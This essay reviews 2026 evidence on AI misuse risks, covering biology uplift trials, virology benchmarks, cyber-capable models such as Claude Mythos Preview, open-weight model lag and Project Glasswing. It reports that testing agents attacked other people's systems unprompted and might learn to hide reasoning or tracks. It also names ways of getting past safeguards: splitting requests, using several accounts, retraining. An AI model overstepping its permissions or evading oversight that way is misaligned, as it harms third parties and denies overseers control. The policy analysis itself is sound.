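The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work and troubleshooting. Its developers left out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. More recently, the 13 models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61% on a similar test about human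 pathogens, against 31% for human experts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. They gave difficult problems from eight sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the beginners weren't using the models' full abilities.

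This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot adds nothing to a web search, which had looked plausible after the studies of 2023 and early 2024. But the design has weaknesses. Only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background were randomly assigned, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and the whole study took place on a computer.

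Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this as evidence that refusals are weak, but their critics can also use it to argue for strengthening them.

### Tests in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus.

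Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to complete more of the steps in each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

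The trial is the best evidence so far for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is only a small part of the problem. It also supports their point in Asterisk that a high benchmark score doesn't mean the real task has become easy. But it can't rule out a substantial effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Five people finished without any AI, so inexperience is not an absolute barrier, at least for simplified tasks in a well-stocked laboratory.

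Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later found another reason for caution when they re-examined the chat logs and notebooks for one of the tasks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. In the original count, 56 people with AI got through the task's planning stage but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The new analysis showed that only 29 had started their final attempt with a workable plan, and that the models had often given wrong advice. On that count, up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, instead of 21%. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

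The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, and only a new trial can show whether better advice leads to more successes. Still, the finding weakens any policy that relies on beginners being clumsy. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Their claim is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and is based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

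### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

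The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and if the leading models stayed proprietary and had protections against users who try to trick them. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The institute's summary doesn't give separate figures for the model safeguards and the screening, so the result supports using both but doesn't show which matters more. Keeping models proprietary is a form of the nonproliferation that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

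They would also reject the percentages, since they think such estimates rest on personal judgement. The record of similar forecasts partly supports them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates. Experts thus underestimated how soon AI would get high test scores and overestimated success in the laboratory. The 1.5% estimate depends on a link between test scores and laboratory success, so the direction of the change it predicts is more credible than the size.

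### Why developers tightened their safeguards

Developers acted before the laboratory results were available. In Anthropic's trials, beginners using its Claude models did notably better on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), OpenAI warned that its models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have committed to adding safeguards once tests suggest that a model could enable extreme harm. The commitment applies before anyone has shown that a real attacker would succeed, so it is the kind of precaution the AI Futures Project defends.

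The safeguards include refusals, filters and the removal of dangerous material from training data. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people can get past filters by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, which is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing. Developers therefore also look for suspicious patterns in an account over time. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, and said it had blocked them. That suggests monitoring can catch trained people as well as beginners, though it doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

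Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can put defences around each of these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor co-wrote, likewise argues that access to knowledge is only part of what an attack requires. The laboratory trial did not test much of this argument, because its participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. New technology may weaken the argument about skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could increasingly coordinate specialised biology software and automated laboratories, which could allow more people to do such work.

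Controlling access to materials is the more promising defence, but the current controls are incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the law does not require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, so some don't. Presidents Biden and Trump both issued orders tying federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening should be compulsory everywhere and that progress is too slow to get ahead of high-risk AI models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* expects that checking orders against lists of known threats will become less reliable as AI improves, which contradicts the essay's claim that such controls work equally well whether or not the attacker has used AI. CSIS also warns that users can undo the safeguards in some specialised biology models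 by retraining them.

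## Cyber-capable models and the authors' revisions in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it would not release it to the public. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. It was the first model to come close to automating a whole attack, a capability for which Narayanan and Kapoor had requested early warning in March 2024.

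Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

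In its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version took over the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

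The simulated networks had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the filters, alarms and people that this test left out, so the result neither confirms nor refutes it.

In the terms of "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Anthropic's decision was a form of nonproliferation, because it kept control of a capability with the developer. But Anthropic's reason for holding the model back supports the authors' argument about refusals. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, since the same skills serve attackers and defenders. A request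 to search a program for flaws may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

Anthropic's solution was to vet customers. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced wider access to a specialised model for "trusted defenders". Vetting gives the developer some information that the model lacks about who is asking. For skills that both attackers and defenders need, it may be more useful than refusals or downstream defences.

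### Thompson's objection and the reply

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best things he had read about AI. He thought the economic evidence fitted it. GDP growth was average, US unemployment was under 5%, and radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace, were still gaining jobs and pay. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even developers do not foresee. He pointed to cyber and biological risks and wrote that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling dangerous products.

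Narayanan and Kapoor replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Thompson had accepted one of their arguments and rejected a separate one. Their economic forecast depends on diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on how much resilience society builds and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Ordinary GDP growth is therefore not evidence that misuse will be mild, and a surge in cyberattacks would not show that AI is about to transform the economy.

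They then named three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, especially when a milder remedy exists; it burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool somebody else misuses; and it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. They argued that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They put voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and called export controls on chips modest. Licences for new models and limits on open-weight releases would be much higher.

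In 2026, the US government took a step that has at least two of these features. Anthropic reported an export control directive that suspended all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came from the executive branch and restricted a developer and its customers rather than any attacker.

Under this definition, precaution counts against a policy. That is reasonable for spam but harder to defend for an engineered epidemic, where waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting for mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they worry mainly about where it would lead. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so they expect governments to go from licensing AI models to restricting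 paid access and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

That is a fair question for Thompson, who did not specify which restrictions he had in mind. But one of their own examples shows that governments can adopt limited restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US Senate bill would at first have criminalised posting any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

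Their other precedents concern tools that both criminals and honest people use. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history shows that restricting a tool can block valuable uses, but the comparison with Mythos is imperfect because encryption can hide a criminal's messages but does not break into computers.

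Automated bug-finding is a closer match. Fuzzers and similar tools have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has already absorbed one jump to superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary measures. However, Mythos Preview found flaws that the older tools had missed. It can also write the attack, whereas a fuzzer produces a crash that an expert still has to investigate.

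In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise a smooth transition. Early internet worms upset the balance for a time, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor think government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to face real risk from AI, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing and rewards for reporting flaws there. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. In 2025, they wrote that such measures weaken resilience, with limited exceptions.

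They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies and organisations, and the US federal government is bad at all of these because of vetoes and procedures built up over decades. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own, and doing so places the burden on the firms that created the risk. The federal government had not taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

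This diagnosis is persuasive, but it weakens the recommendation. If a government is unlikely to build resilience, the realistic alternative to restricting AI may be doing very little. Narayanan and Kapoor answer, as they did in 2025, that restrictions are brittle. That is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but a weaker reason to give up whatever delay they provide.

### How far open models lag

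Narayanan and Kapoor say nonproliferation can gain very little time, because publicly available models are "at most a few months" behind the best ones. Several groups have measured the lag. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short cyber tasks and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

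Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a similar pattern for another Chinese model, although CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

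So the lag is months, not years, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but four to eight months is more than "a few" suggests. A lag that long can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend, and AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

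In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) suggests that open models do worse on long simulated attacks because they generalise less well than their scores on short tasks imply. He nevertheless expects the narrowing gap to change the balance between attackers and defenders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, so an attacker would not have to remove them. Price also matters because an attacker can try many times. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

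### What a few months are worth to defenders

Delay helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws in the meantime, and the early results from Glasswing were very uneven. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

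Open-source projects were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The number patched was probably somewhat higher, since maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Most also still had time left before the usual deadline, but some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the numbers and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's simulations do not settle that dispute because they measure whole attacks, though Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of other models in them.

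A lead of a few months can be tight given how the software industry discloses flaws. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, but if a patch comes out within that time, they publish about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. A flaw found on the first day of a four-month lead and patched just before the 90 days end would be published after about four and a half months. By then, attackers with open models might already be able to find it themselves.

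A few months can therefore be very valuable to a company like Mozilla, which controls its code and can send updates to its users. They are less valuable to a volunteer project with a long queue of reports, and least valuable to a hospital that is slow to install updates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about hospitals and schools. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

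Narayanan and Kapoor treat the delay mainly as a postponement, but it could also give defenders a repeated advantage. If developers gave each new model to defenders first, defenders would stay several months ahead of anyone who relied on open models, and could use that time to fix the vulnerabilities the newest model finds. This would not protect them from a government with its own model or a thief who had stolen one, and the advantage would last only as long as every leading developer took part.

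### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing attacked other people's computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Nobody had told the agents to do harm, so the incidents were not misuse. They are still relevant to misuse because a criminal could give similar agents such an order.

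Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

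The first admission affects a basic premise of their argument, that AI's harms arise in deployment and not in the laboratory. The third matters more for misuse. In 2024 they rated cyber risk low on the assumption of a fairly stable balance between attackers and defenders, and they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance. They are not certain, but they believe there is enough evidence to justify urgent action. This is a form of precaution, although they favour measures far milder than a ban.

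Narayanan and Kapoor think cyberattacks are unusual because agents can carry them out by themselves, and they want separate defences against biological risks and the dangers of military AI. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. In 2024, they saw no legal way to make developers share the burden of misuse. The new proposal only partly addresses this, since it covers an agent's actions but leaves open who should pay when a customer uses a model to commit a crime.

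Many safety researchers blamed the incidents on a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while many security professionals blamed companies for neglecting ordinary precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agreed with the security professionals, but said that controlling more capable agents will require new research. They would spend extra money on such controls before spending it on alignment.

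They also argued that much of their framework had held up, especially their "continuity hypothesis". They said agents had misbehaved in public while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and that the strong reaction had put pressure on companies. This record is somewhat reassuring about accidents, though it would not include an agent that hid its tracks well. It is less reassuring about misuse, because human attackers try to stay hidden until they strike and have no reason to start with a small, visible failure.

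In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote published in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework would hold unless there was a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Mythos Preview's cyber skills rose well above the existing trend without any such break, which suggests that smaller changes can affect misuse. A jump in one field may matter a great deal to people defending a hospital network even if it has little effect on the whole economy.

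*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the 2025 essay's recommendations may be right because AI is not normal, which would make it too dangerous for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up. *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, presented the authors' case as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide. For misuse, that claim depends on how well precedents such as the fuzzer apply to models that can carry out attacks by themselves.

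In November, the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central", with alignment as one of a broad range of measures. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and plan to measure specific harms and propose ways to strengthen resilience. This work could fill a gap in the 2025 essay, which listed dozens of policies without costs or priorities.

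### The Binance theft and the Minab strike

In late October 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers had apparently stolen billions of dollars. How much AI contributed is in dispute, and the theft's implications for Narayanan and Kapoor's position depend on the answer. A theft in which attackers hijacked a company's own AI tool would be weak evidence about whether AI makes attackers stronger. It would instead show a drawback of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that defenders adopt AI quickly, because every tool with access to valuable systems gives attackers another way in.

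The Binance theft came just after a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) saw that wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But he considered cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new harm to society because thieves have robbed the industry for years. To use the theft as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, an investigator would have to show that the attackers would have failed, or stolen much less, without AI.

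The other case is a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, and the role of AI is contested.

If the press reports are right, the strike was a disastrous error by an authorised user, not misuse, so it cannot show whether email filters, software patches or controls on DNA orders would stop a criminal or a terrorist. Still, it shows how much "AI as Normal Technology" left out by setting military AI aside. For non-military uses, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on checks between a model's output and the harm. In a targeting system, the main check is a person who reviews each target, and that person has little time for each one when an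 army strikes a thousand in a day.
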